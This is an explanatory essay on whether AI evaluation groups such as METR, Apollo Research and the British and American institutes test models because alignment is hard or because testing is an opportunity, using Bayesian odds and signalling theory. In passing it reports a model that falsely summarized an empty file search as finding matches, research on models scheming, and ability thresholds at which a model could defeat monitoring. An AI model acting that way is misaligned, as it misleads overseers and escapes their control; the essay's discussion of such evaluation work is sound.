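# How to tell whether AI evaluation organizations measure because alignment is hard or because measurement is where the opportunity is

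## Evaluation organizations and the two explanations for their work

An AI evaluation organization mainly tests AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour and reports the results. The best known are two private groups, METR and Apollo Research, and two government institutes, one British and one American. All four date from 2022 or 2023. Many who founded or joined them believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, yet the organizations put most of their effort into finding out what AI systems can do and much less into making them safe.

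There are two common explanations for why AI evaluation organizations focus on measurement. One is that their leaders doubt anyone will work out how to make very capable AI safe in time, so they think the world needs warnings and limits more than another safety researcher. The other is that measurement was a good opportunity because few people were doing it, donors would fund it, and companies and governments wanted it. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, since an observer would see worried people running tests in either case. Distinguishing them requires care in defining the terms and identifying the organizations.

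### Alignment and evaluation

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, such as human approval, and a system may learn to raise its score in ways nobody wanted. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, in 2021 after leading alignment work at OpenAI. ARC expects present methods to produce "severe misalignment" if developers scale them up far enough, but acknowledges that practitioners may adapt before the failures become catastrophic.

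That is a view about alignment difficulty, meaning how much research, time and luck it would take to align systems more capable than people. It is separate from the probability of catastrophe. Someone can think alignment is very hard but catastrophe is unlikely because she expects governments to stop dangerous projects, or think alignment is fairly easy but still fear that a terrorist will use a perfectly obedient system to make a weapon.

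An evaluation gives a system a task and scores the result. A simple example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions from the company Scale AI and the US government's AI testing center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the questions concern procedures with both harmless and harmful uses, such as synthesizing a protein. Scale tested about 30 leading models. Typical accuracy was around 50%, and the best models reached roughly 67%. Scale also checked whether the models held back when a question carried high risk and little benefit. They usually answered, even when they recognized the question as potentially dangerous.

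Accuracy here measures ability, and holding back measures behaviour. Neither score changes the model. Somebody still has to retrain it or build filters around it, and making sure that a much more capable successor will behave well in untested situations is an unsolved research problem. Measuring models and making them safe do overlap, however. Testers who defeat a company's safeguards often tell the company how they did it, and the company repairs the safeguards. Testing whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test also bears directly on alignment. The important distinction for these organizations is whether most of their work goes into measuring models or making them safe.

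### The organizations

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, and counts 2023 as its first full year. Early that year, the team was giving language models a server, tools and a goal to test whether they could carry out the steps an AI would need to copy itself and keep running without human help. One task asked text-davinci-003, then among OpenAI's most capable public models, to improve the program that controlled it. The model searched a file, got a blank result, and wrote a summary as if it had found matches.

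In December 2023 the team left ARC and became an independent nonprofit called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. ARC Evals announced the departure as the end of an "incubation period". The move therefore seems planned, and it was probably not a judgment on alignment theory, which ARC continued to work on and still pursues. METR now lists 25 technical staff and seven in operations, besides its leaders and policy staff. It mainly publishes research on the abilities of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) and assessments of particular developers. More recently it has also studied whether agents might take actions no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. Its early work included a prototype of what became responsible scaling policies, in which a developer ties its safeguards to measured abilities.

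Apollo Research started in 2023 and concentrates on scheming, which its *About Apollo* defines as advanced AI "covertly pursuing misaligned objectives". In 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and published what it regards as the first evidence that leading models can scheme. By 2025 it was running evaluations for all the major AI companies. Apollo operated under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles money and legal duties for a younger project, until January 2026. It then became a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. It has offices in London and San Francisco. Alongside its evaluations, it now offers Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents for dangerous behaviour.

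The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is by far the larger of the two government bodies. It grew out of a Frontier AI Taskforce, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched it in November 2023 at the AI summit at Bletchley Park. A reorganization in July 2026 moved it from the science and technology department to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The institute reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It mainly tests leading models before and after release. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an exercise in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI worked through a 32-step attack on a corporate network far faster than the 20 hours a skilled human hacker would usually need. The institute has no power to regulate, and it shares much of its research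 only with certain agencies and companies.

AISI also fits the puzzle least well because, whatever its reasons for testing, it works on alignment too. Its listed research areas include alignment and control (overseeing AI systems so that they do little damage even if they are somewhat misaligned). It is also putting more than £15 million into grants for work on solutions.

The American counterpart also dates from November 2023 and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026, "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation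 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", under voluntary agreements with developers, and to assess foreign systems. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published in early November, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, and reports that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Later that month, however, the center released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means how much a model adds to what a person could already do.

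### Difficulty-driven and opportunity-driven work

A strategy is difficulty-driven if the people behind it chose it because they think research is unlikely to solve alignment in time. Their reasoning is roughly that if alignment research will not finish before dangerous systems arrive, one more researcher adds little, and delay, or at least caution at the right moment, would help more. They think companies and governments will not accept delay without evidence that a particular system is dangerous, so somebody should produce that evidence. This view depends on how hard alignment is relative to the time available, so a person can hold it without thinking alignment is impossible. They might think it needs ten years when there are only three, or that a single extra year with very capable models would be enough.

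A strategy is opportunity-driven if the people who chose it did so because the work was tractable, neglected, fundable, in demand or suited to the people available. The founding of the British institute shows how this can happen. In 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He told The New York Times that they had said AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. His case for a public testing body was that "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." Someone could fully accept that argument whether they thought alignment was easy or hard, or had no opinion on it.

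"Opportunity-driven" is a neutral term here. Research groups of every kind consider what they can get done, including alignment theorists. The Alignment Research Center, for example, expects to keep to its theoretical problems until it either becomes "more pessimistic about tractability" or grows enough to branch out. The term also doesn't imply that anyone was motivated by money. Outside its senior leadership, AISI pays at most £145,000 a year, and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. That is decent evidence of sincerity, but both explanations assume sincerity, so it doesn't help choose between them.

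Being pessimistic about the tractability of alignment research, the subject of ARC's remark, means thinking that alignment is hard. If ARC gave up theory for testing on that ground, difficulty would explain the change, even though "tractability" sounds like a word about opportunity. It matters which work the word refers to. A researcher who takes up measurement because a useful test looks achievable in six months is judging the tractability of measurement, and she may be quite optimistic about alignment.

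Both explanations can also hold at once. When Apollo Research (2026) explained why it was becoming a company, it first cited "quickly growing market demand" for its research and evaluations, and then argued that safety research and tools are "drastically behind" what the risks require. The demand is clearly an opportunity. The lag could fit either explanation, because research can be behind when the problem is hard or when too few people have worked on it, and in the second case the lag is also an opportunity.

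The two motives can combine in more than one way. Either might have been enough alone, if a group was so pessimistic about alignment that it would have measured even without eager funders, and so well placed to measure that it would have done so even if alignment had looked easy. Asking which motive was the "real" one then has no good answer. Or the group might have needed both, with pessimism making it willing to leave alignment research and a grant or government contract making the move possible. A founder could sincerely say "we were worried and there was a gap" in either case.

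Organizations are also made up of people who disagree. Apollo's new board reserves one of its three seats for a "mission director", independent of the company and its funders, who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress. Apollo would have little reason to create this seat unless it expected that investors' interests might some day conflict with the mission. METR's donors include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British institute, and such a mixed group is unlikely to share one estimate of how hard alignment is. Even one person can move between alignment research and evaluation more than once. Christiano founded ARC to do alignment theory, had an evaluation team growing there too, became head of safety at the American institute in 2024, and returned to run ARC in August 2026.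 It is therefore more accurate to ask why a particular founder started testing, or why a particular donor paid for it, than to ask what METR or AISI believes.

### Why the answer matters

Few outsiders can judge for themselves how hard alignment is, but they can see what well-informed people work on. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. When people with that kind of experience leave alignment research to others, outsiders naturally take the choice as expert testimony that the research will probably not work. That inference depends on the group having chosen testing because alignment is hard. If it chose testing because testing was neglected and somebody offered to pay for it, the choice is strong evidence about the market for evaluations and very weak evidence about alignment.

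Mistaking one explanation for the other can lead to bad decisions about funding and careers. A donor might be deciding between a theory group like ARC and a testing group like METR. If she wrongly concludes that METR's people chose testing because they think alignment is out of reach, she may withhold money from theory that could have succeeded. If they do think that and she puts their choice down to convenience, she misses a warning from some of the people best placed to give one. A graduate choosing between the two kinds of job has the same problem, with several years of her life at stake.

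The errors can also reinforce each other. Suppose donors shift funding to evaluation partly because evaluators seem to have given up on alignment. New evaluation groups then form because funding is available, and the next donor counts them as more experts who have given up on alignment. The apparent consensus grows even though nobody has made a new judgement about alignment.

Demand could also explain why governments set up AI evaluation organizations. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security center the following year. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, who helped organize the visit, explained the interest to The New York Times by saying that governments "need to play catch-up" with the technology. Her explanation is about demand, so the center's opening does not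 show that more experts think alignment is hard.

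## What makes a sign informative

An observer has to infer from a group's behaviour why its leaders chose to test AI systems. Almost any behaviour is possible under either explanation. Leaders who doubt that alignment research will succeed might still accept a government contract, and those who took up testing for the contracts might still warn about catastrophe. So a fact is a sign of one explanation only when it is more probable under that explanation than under the other.

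### The strength of a single sign

Bayes' rule, a theorem from the 18th century, turns this idea into arithmetic. Its most convenient form for comparing two explanations uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more probable the observer finds one explanation than the other before she learns the fact, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the fact if difficulty drove the group's choice, divided by its probability if opportunity did. A ratio above 1 favours difficulty, a ratio below 1 favours opportunity, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

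An example with invented numbers shows why the ratio matters. Suppose an observer gives even odds, 1 to 1, that a testing group is difficulty-driven rather than opportunity-driven, then learns that it has accepted a government grant. She thinks a difficulty-driven group would accept with probability 0.6 and an opportunity-driven group with probability 0.7. The ratio is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, so her odds that the group is difficulty-driven become 0.86 to 1. Her probability falls only from 50% to 46% (0.86/1.86), so she has learned almost nothing about the group's motive.

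Suppose instead she learns that the group kept testing for a danger after its main customer stopped paying for those tests. She gives this a probability of 0.7 under difficulty and 0.3 under opportunity. The ratio is 2.33, so her probability for difficulty rises from 50% to 70%. If the group had dropped the tests, the ratio would have been 0.43 and her probability would have fallen to 30%.

The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who initially saw only a 20% chance that the group measures because alignment is hard would raise it to 37% after the same news about the unpaid tests. Two people can therefore agree on how strong a sign is and still disagree about the group.

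These percentages apply only when exactly one explanation is true. When a founder has both motives, the observer can instead ask whether she would have gone into measurement even if she had expected researchers to solve alignment in time. Her choice is evidence about alignment only if the answer is no.

### What a choice reveals

A sign is useful only if the two explanations predict different things. These groups' choice to measure doesn't meet this requirement, because both explanations are meant to account for it. Still, revealed preference, an influential idea in economics, seems to support reading the choice as a judgment about alignment.

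Economists in the early 20th century explained purchases by preferences or by utility, roughly the satisfaction a buyer gets from goods, but nobody could observe either directly. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from choices instead, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*). Suppose a shopper with $10 spends it on a basket of bread when she could have bought a basket of rice for $9. Her choice reveals that she prefers the bread. If the rice had cost $12, her purchase wouldn't have revealed which she preferred, since she couldn't have bought the rice. And if she buys the rice next week when she could afford either, no single stable preference fits both purchases.

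The method worked well for studying demand. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts how Houthakker showed in 1950 that restrictions on choices alone could reproduce everything the older theory implied about demand. In 1967 Afriat showed how to build a utility function from a finite set of observed choices. Economists now use such functions to predict what people will choose in situations nobody has observed yet.

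Part of this also applies to evaluation organizations. The $12 rice example shows why it matters what else a person could have done. A graduate who joins a testing group reveals a preference for that job if she also had an offer from an alignment group, but not if every alignment group had turned her down.

But preferring a job is different from holding a belief about alignment. Beck describes a standard objection to revealed preference, which he traces to Rosenberg and Hausman. It holds that nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believed. In one example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that she likes wasabi will make bad predictions about what she chooses to eat next.

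The same gap prevents an observer from inferring the belief from the choice. Imagine two engineers with opposite views of alignment who leave an alignment team for the same testing job, both hoping to prevent a catastrophe. One thinks alignment research will come too late and wants evidence that would justify limits on AI. The other thinks the research is going well without her and that too few people are checking what current models can do.

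The economist Amartya Sen made a related criticism that concerns motives more than beliefs. In a passage from "Rational Fools" (1977), reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he objected that economists use a single ranking of options to represent a person's interests, her welfare, what she thinks should be done and what she actually does. Someone with no use for these distinctions, Sen wrote, "must be a bit of a fool". A testing job might advance an engineer's career, match her idea of what the world needs, or both, and her accepting it doesn't show which.

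Watching a researcher for longer doesn't fully solve the problem. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's goals or norms. In his example, discussed in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, a dinner guest declines the last apple in a basket but would take one if there were two. The choices look inconsistent until the observer knows that the guest is being polite. Similarly, a researcher might pass up an alignment group's only vacancy because a colleague would fill it better, then join when the group has several. An observer who saw only her choices might think she had changed her mind about alignment.

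Some philosophers defend revealed preference, arguing that it lets economists predict behaviour without settling disputed questions about psychology. Beck replies that a theory can keep that advantage while treating preferences as mental states, defined by their causes and effects. Whoever is right about economics, the defence doesn't much help a donor who wants to learn about alignment from evaluators' careers, because she needs to know what the evaluators believe. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists had mistaken a legitimate concern about testing their theories for a ban on mentioning subjective states. On his view, an observer can use people's explanations of themselves as evidence if she also considers why they might give those explanations.

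Choices reveal beliefs fairly well when the reward depends on whether the belief is true. Someone who bets $100 at even odds that alignment will still be unsolved in 2035 presumably thinks this is more likely than not. Evaluation organizations seldom make bets this clear, but some of their decisions make much more sense if alignment is hard than if it is easy.

### A cost that depends on the motive

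A group's words and actions can also mislead because the group knows people are watching. If donors like to hear that a founder is worried about alignment, she has a reason to say so even if she isn't. The second requirement is therefore that the act would leave the group worse off if its professed motive were false.

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when such an act is convincing. He imagined an employer who can't tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be. The employer can see what Spence called indices, such as age, which the applicant can't change, and signals, such as education, which the applicant can change at a cost.

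In his main example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a more productive worker is worth 2. Education adds nothing to anyone's productivity. It does cost the less productive worker more, in money and effort: *y* units cost her *y*, while they cost the more productive worker only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Nobody gains from education beyond *y*\*, or from stopping partway there, so each worker chooses between none and exactly *y*\*:

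- The less productive worker gets 1 without education and 2 − *y*\* with it, so she goes without if *y*\* is greater than 1.
- The more productive worker gets 1 without education and 2 − *y*\*/2 with it, so she studies if *y*\* is less than 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two workers. At 1.5, the less productive worker would end up with 0.5 if she studied, so she takes the basic wage of 1 instead. The more productive worker studies, because doing so leaves her with 1.25. The employer can then infer each worker's productivity exactly from education, even though the education produced nothing. Below 1, both workers would study, and above 2 neither would.

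For an evaluation organization, the hidden quality is its leaders' reason for choosing to measure. An act is informative if leaders who measure because they think alignment is hard give up less by it, or gain more from it, than leaders who measure because they see an opportunity. Even a large sacrifice is uninformative if it is the same for both groups. For example, staff at the British institute gave up the same pay whatever their motive.

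Supporting a pause in AI development may be more revealing. A group that sells tests of new models would lose some business during a pause. Leaders who think alignment needs more time would still get something they badly want, while those who entered the field because of the demand would mostly lose customers.

A signature can be better evidence of a group's motive when signing costs the group money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of difficulty-driven groups and 80% of opportunity-driven groups would sign a statement about the dangers of misaligned AI if signing were free. A signature would then raise an undecided observer's confidence that a group is difficulty-driven from 50% to only 53%. If signing meant losing a major contract, and the shares fell to 60% and 20%, a signature would raise her confidence to 75%.

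Spence also showed that a signal can become universal, and so carry no information, even if it takes time or money to acquire. If half the applicants are less productive and the employer assumes that anyone without a small qualification is one of them, everyone may decide the qualification is worth getting. The employer then keeps requiring it even though it doesn't show who is more productive. Evaluators' expressions of concern about catastrophe could become equally uninformative if staff and donors expected them from every group.

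Spence's model differs from AI evaluation in two ways. First, Spence assumed many job applicants, each appearing too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, whereas evaluation organizations are few, publish repeatedly, and may lose people's trust if caught in a falsehood. That risk can make even a plain statement informative, although it works poorly for statements about private motives because outsiders can seldom prove a founder wrong about her own reasons. Second, Spence's employer eventually learns how productive each worker is and corrects her beliefs, but nobody learns why a founder chose to measure. The probabilities an observer assigns to evaluators' behaviour are therefore judgements that can't be checked against a record of known cases.

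Spence's indices avoid some of these difficulties. He counted a person's past record among them, since nobody can change it afterwards. If a founder left alignment research before donors were paying for evaluations, she can't have left for their money, whether or not she gave anything up by leaving.

### Predictions made in advance

In hindsight, almost any behaviour can seem to fit an explanation. Suppose a testing group hires three alignment researchers. A supporter of the difficulty explanation might say that frightened people would do this because they would want to try everything. If the group had hired none, the same supporter might have said that its leaders had given up on alignment. Each account sounds reasonable, but accepting both makes the explanation impossible to test.

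Under any one explanation, the probabilities that the group hires alignment researchers and that it doesn't must add up to 100%. Someone who would have called whichever outcome occurred 80% likely has assigned probabilities that total 160%. Writing down the probabilities before learning the outcome prevents this mistake and forces the explanation's supporter to say which result would count against it. The prediction also needs a deadline and a definition. "The group will return to alignment research" can never be proven wrong without a deadline, and it is nearly uninformative if one blog post counts as a return.

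For events that have already happened, an observer can't fully meet this requirement. But she can derive each prediction from the explanation before looking up what a particular group did, or ask someone who doesn't know the record to set the probabilities. Organizations sometimes help by saying early what would lead them to change direction. The Alignment Research Center, for example, said it would stay with theory until it grew or became more pessimistic about tractability.

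### Facts outsiders can observe

The requirement that outsiders can observe a sign conflicts with the requirement that it involve giving something up, because many of the most revealing sacrifices happen in private. Outsiders may learn that a group accepted a developer's contract, but they rarely hear about contracts it refused, and they usually don't know what other jobs a researcher could have had when she took hers.

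Hearing of no refusals is weaker evidence when few refusals become public. Suppose 60% of difficulty-driven groups and 20% of opportunity-driven groups would refuse a certain contract, and an observer starts with a 50% probability that a group is difficulty-driven. If every refusal became public, hearing of none would lower that probability to 33%. If only a quarter became public, hearing of none would lower it only to 47%. A public refusal would still raise it to 75%, as long as both kinds of group were equally likely to disclose one. They may well not be, since a group that wants to look principled has good reason to publicize its refusals.

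A belief about what an act reveals can't be tested if nobody performs the act. In one version of Spence's model, the employer has a belief about highly educated applicants, but nobody gets that much education, so nothing contradicts the belief. Similarly, an observer could be sure that only a true pessimist would close a successful testing group to campaign for a pause, but she will never find out whether she was right if no group does it.

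### What each explanation predicts

Seven kinds of evidence meet these requirements to varying degrees. Stated reasons are easy to observe but also easy to invent, so they are stronger evidence when they date from before a group had customers to please. A change in what governments want is useful because it comes from outside the group and leads motives that previously produced the same work to produce different work. Some of the signs overlap, so they don't count as seven independent pieces of evidence.

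Two of the predictions need careful wording. A leader may give a high probability of catastrophe because she fears terrorists or war, so the relevant figure is her probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI, compared with that of similar people who stayed in alignment research. Support for capability thresholds, measured levels of ability at which a developer should add protections or stop, is also ambiguous, because a threshold that only triggers more testing creates work for testers whatever they believe. Leaders who measure because they think alignment is hard should care especially about the point at which development has to stop.

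| Sign | Prediction if difficulty drove the choice | Prediction if opportunity drove the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | Early documents say that alignment research will probably come too late, and that measurement can win time or justify limits. | Early documents stress that measurement is neglected, feasible, in demand or suited to the team. |
| Catastrophe probabilities | Leaders give misaligned AI a higher chance of causing catastrophe than comparable alignment researchers do, and cite the difficulty of alignment. | Leaders' estimates are similar to those of comparable alignment researchers, or differ for reasons unrelated to alignment. |
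| Support for pauses or thresholds | Leaders favour a pause, or thresholds that stop development until a developer can show its system is safe, even at a cost to their own group. | Leaders favour testing, reporting and added protections, and avoid demands that would alienate customers or funders. |
| Dangers tested | Tests concentrate on what could go wrong without human malice, such as AI systems that deceive their overseers, copy themselves or automate AI research. | Tests follow what customers request and what the team can measure well, including help with cyberattacks or weapons. |
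| Funding | The group starts before much money is available and gives up income that would restrict its tests or its freedom to publish. | The group starts or expands when money appears, and its work follows the interests of those who pay. |
| Reaction to shifts in policy demand | The group keeps working on misalignment when governments lose interest, even if it changes its vocabulary. | The group moves its staff and tests towards the governments' new priorities. |
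| Return to alignment research | Leaders return after they come to think alignment is easier or that there is more time, and otherwise stay away. | Leaders return when alignment work gains funding or demand, or when measurement becomes crowded, without changing their view of its difficulty. |

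## The reasons evaluators give for measuring

The most direct evidence of why a group measures is what its founders say. METR has the longest record, because its founder, Beth Barnes, has publicly explained its purpose at least four times. She gave a talk in early 2023, when the team was still part of the Alignment Research Center. She answered questions from Daniel Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* in July 2024 and from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, in 2025. In early 2026 she replied to critics online. Barnes had worked on alignment at OpenAI before she left in the summer of 2022 to work on evaluations, so an outsider might well read her move as a judgment on alignment research.

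### Time for alignment research

In the 2023 talk, Barnes said a company might build a catastrophic system either because its staff wrongly think the system is safe, or because they know it is risky but expect a competitor to do something just as dangerous if they hold back. A test that reliably identified such a system would prevent the first mistake. It would also ease the competitive pressure if it were concrete enough for companies to agree beforehand on what they would do when a model failed it. She hoped this might give researchers about a year when models were already very capable, which they could spend studying those models and using them to do alignment research.

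This argument is the closest Barnes comes to the difficulty explanation. An extra year is worth little to someone who expects alignment research to finish on time or to someone who thinks the research isn't making progress, and Barnes said plainly that evaluators couldn't postpone things indefinitely. Her argument holds only if alignment research is unfinished when dangerous models arrive and then advances quickly with those models' help.

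She explained that second assumption to Filan with an imaginary ten-point scale of AI ability. A model at level 5 can do a great deal of alignment research, and a model at level 6 can carry out an elaborate scheme against its developers. If monitoring and other restrictions take two points off what a model can do, a restricted model can't carry out the scheme until its unrestricted ability reaches 8. Developers can therefore get useful research from models between levels 5 and 8, which can't yet scheme successfully. Barnes expects AI to do so much alignment research in that period that her own thinking about even more capable systems would be of little use by comparison.

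In 2025 Barnes applied similar reasoning to careers. Alignment researchers often say they join AI companies because they need the latest models. Barnes answered that if this year's models make research much more productive than last year's did, next year's will do the same, and what researchers achieve now is a small part of what they will achieve later. Researchers who believe this should worry less about their output today and more about having plenty of time once the models are good, "which maybe points to working on evals", as Barnes told 80,000 Hours. On this view, alignment research is a poor use of time now even if the problem is quite solvable. Someone who sees only that a researcher moved to evals can't tell whether she holds this view or thinks alignment is hopeless.

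### A job nobody was doing

Barnes also gave reasons unrelated to how hard alignment is. In 2023 she said that it would be good if somebody had the job of looking at models and deciding whether they were going to kill us, and that her team was trying to take on that job. She wasn't sure exactly how the work would pay off, but she expected to learn how tractable it was over the next year or so by seeing whether the team made progress. People often talk this way when they have found a promising gap and want to see whether they can fill it.

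The gap existed because building a good test is tedious. It means organizing people to attempt the tasks and checking that the data aren't broken, which Barnes described to Filan as "a lot of schlep". Few academics bother, because they can get much of the credit for a careless test. She saw the same reluctance in companies, where technical staff would rather improve algorithms than collect data from people. METR wanted to time skilled professionals on its tasks so that it could express a model's ability as the length of task it could manage, but it couldn't find a suitable outside supplier, so its own staff did the organizing. She also thought a nonprofit had advantages over the alternatives, because it has no product to launch and can expect to survive a change of government.

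Near the end of her 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, while listing work she wanted other people to take on, she said that METR just happened to focus on evaluations and that she didn't think this was "because evals are more important than everything else". She then turned to safeguards that hardly anyone had tried, such as removing dangerous knowledge from models or taking material about scheming AI out of their training data. A founder who measured because she thought work on safeguards was hopeless would be unlikely to complain that people had neglected the basic ideas.

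Barnes also regretted that so few people were working in her old field. At OpenAI she had studied debate, a method for supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor. Copies of the model argue over an answer until a person who can't follow the whole answer can judge one small sub-question. The hope is that developers could then reward models for correct answers rather than merely convincing ones. It would be odd for Barnes to want more people doing this work if she had left because she thought it would fail. But she might think it has a modest chance of success and deserves more effort, so her regret is only moderate evidence that she moved to measurement for the opportunity.

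An observer can combine such remarks by multiplying their likelihood ratios. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a difficulty-driven founder would mention buying time with probability 0.6 and an opportunity-driven founder with probability 0.3, a ratio of 2. Suppose also that the probabilities of saying that her group merely happens to do evaluations are 0.2 and 0.5, a ratio of 0.4. If, under either explanation, making one remark doesn't change the chance of making the other, the combined ratio is 0.8, which lowers the observer's confidence in the difficulty explanation from 50% to 44%. Someone who quoted only the first remark would have reached 67%.

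### How far the account has changed

In 2026 Barnes set out METR's theory of change, its account of how its work is meant to lead to a better outcome. METR exists to keep AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise, and to provide an expert body with as few conflicts of interest as possible. It keeps asking how dangerous current and near-future systems are, and tries to explain rather than persuade. Barnes named several ways this might help. If politicians become much more willing to act, METR can help them act sensibly. It can find flaws that companies have missed in their alignment work and other protections. It can also make it more likely that companies disclose incidents of misaligned behaviour and that somebody analyses them well.

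All of these reasons fit both explanations, because a pessimist about alignment and an optimist who thought companies were careless would both want the world warned in advance.

Barnes thought the broad account had changed little since METR began. She said her memory wasn't good and that she might once have put more weight on conditional commitments, in which a company promises to take certain precautions, or to stop, if its models reach a certain ability.

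The earlier statements mostly support what she says about METR's central question. In 2024 she told Filan that the mission was to "have the world not be taken by surprise by dangerous AI stuff happening". In 2025 she said METR was trying to work out how to tell whether models are about to kill you, almost exactly the job she had described two years before. Her reason for starting with ability rather than alignment also stayed the same. In 2023 the models her team tested didn't refuse dangerous tasks, so the only reason to think them safe was that they weren't capable enough. She told Filan that METR would test whatever the case for safety most depended on, which might later be control or alignment.

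Her account of how the answers would help has changed more. She was right to doubt her memory about commitments. In 2023, much of her argument depended on agreements among companies. In 2024, she said that she, Paul Christiano and Hjalmar Wijk had been thinking since late 2022 about what companies should commit to. She also said that encouraging and advising on such policies made up much of METR's policy work, although policy was only about 10% of what METR did. Her 2026 list doesn't include commitments.

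The extra year for alignment research is also missing from that list. This is the more important omission for anyone trying to learn about alignment from METR's existence, because the extra year had been the link between measurement and the state of alignment research. She may still believe in it and have left it out of a short reply.

She also reversed her view on publishing. In 2023 the team kept the capabilities and techniques it discovered private by default, for fear of helping someone build dangerous systems sooner. Barnes later told 80,000 Hours that she had pictured safety and capabilities as two runners, each moving at its own speed. She now thought that investment in safety depends on how much people outside the companies understand, and that without publication this knowledge stays with the companies and their investors. Keeping the world from being surprised therefore requires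 publishing results, although a plan based on agreements among a few companies can work with confidential ones.

According to the same interview, METR assumed in its early proposals that society would want to keep the total risk of catastrophe from AI below 1%. By 2025 Barnes thought this was no longer likely, and that getting companies to take the most basic precautions might be better than designing a rigorous safety case that nobody would make. She blamed short timelines and how little companies were doing. She was pessimistic in a sense, but more about the lack of time and companies' conduct than about whether alignment research can succeed.

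### What recruits and donors were supporting

The people who joined or funded an evaluation organization may have had different reasons from its founder. In the 2026 exchange, Oliver Habryka, who had assessed both METR and Apollo for grants, argued that conditional commitments had attracted them. Evaluators would measure whether a model had become dangerous, and people in companies and governments would supply the response if it had. He estimated that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding had gone into plans of this kind, and he remembered the commitments as central in his conversations with people thinking of joining METR or Apollo. He considered the whole effort a waste of resources.

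Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop responsible scaling policies and now works on Anthropic's, disagreed. He said the emphasis on evaluations came before the commitments, attracted more resources than they did at nearly every point, and had benefits that didn't depend on them. Habryka accepted that METR had started with evaluations, but said evaluations became fashionable only when the commitments did. He had also said that most of Anthropic's safety efforts were oriented around its scaling policy, but cut the share to 15–20% when Karnofsky objected. Habryka's 60% is probably best read as one well-placed person's impression.

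The order hardly matters at METR because, by Barnes's dates, her departure from OpenAI and her first work on commitments were only a few months apart.

Even if Habryka is right about the recruits, they may not have thought alignment was hard. A promise to stop until protections are ready appeals to people who doubt they will be, but Karnofsky (2026), speaking for himself and not for METR, describes more modest aims in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wanted to make companies work urgently on protections, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about which abilities are dangerous. A substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal". The first aim makes sense only if companies can develop decent protections when pressed, and a recruit could have joined on that basis while being fairly hopeful about alignment.

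### Whether METR took people from alignment research

Barnes also denied that METR had used up much of the field's experienced technical talent. She first said that only two or three employees had been doing full-time technical safety work before joining. She said she kept track of this when hiring because she didn't want to pull people away from other good work.

Another participant disagreed. They recognized about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years, and named 14 of them, including Barnes. The participant thought these people would probably be working on something related if METR didn't exist.

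Barnes went through the 14 one by one. She counted Lawrence Chan, who had worked at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research and at ARC. She also counted herself and her 2024 interviewer, who has since joined METR, but considered neither typical. She was unsure about one more person and said it would be reasonable to count a former grant-maker. Most of the others either had never held a full-time technical safety job, as far as she knew, or had worked in policy, grant-making or operations. She then added David Rein, whom the critic had missed and whom she considered the clearest example. That makes four by her own standard and perhaps six by a looser one. She conceded that her original wording had overstated the case. For comparison, she listed 30 people at Anthropic who had previously worked on safety elsewhere, and expected to be wrong about two of them.

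| | Barnes | Her critic |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | A full-time technical safety job before METR | Long involvement in AI safety, and a likely alternative in the field |
| First figure | Two or three | 14 named, from about half the staff list |
| After discussion | Four, or up to six with doubtful cases | Accepted that many of the 14 weren't technical researchers, but held that her first figure was too low |

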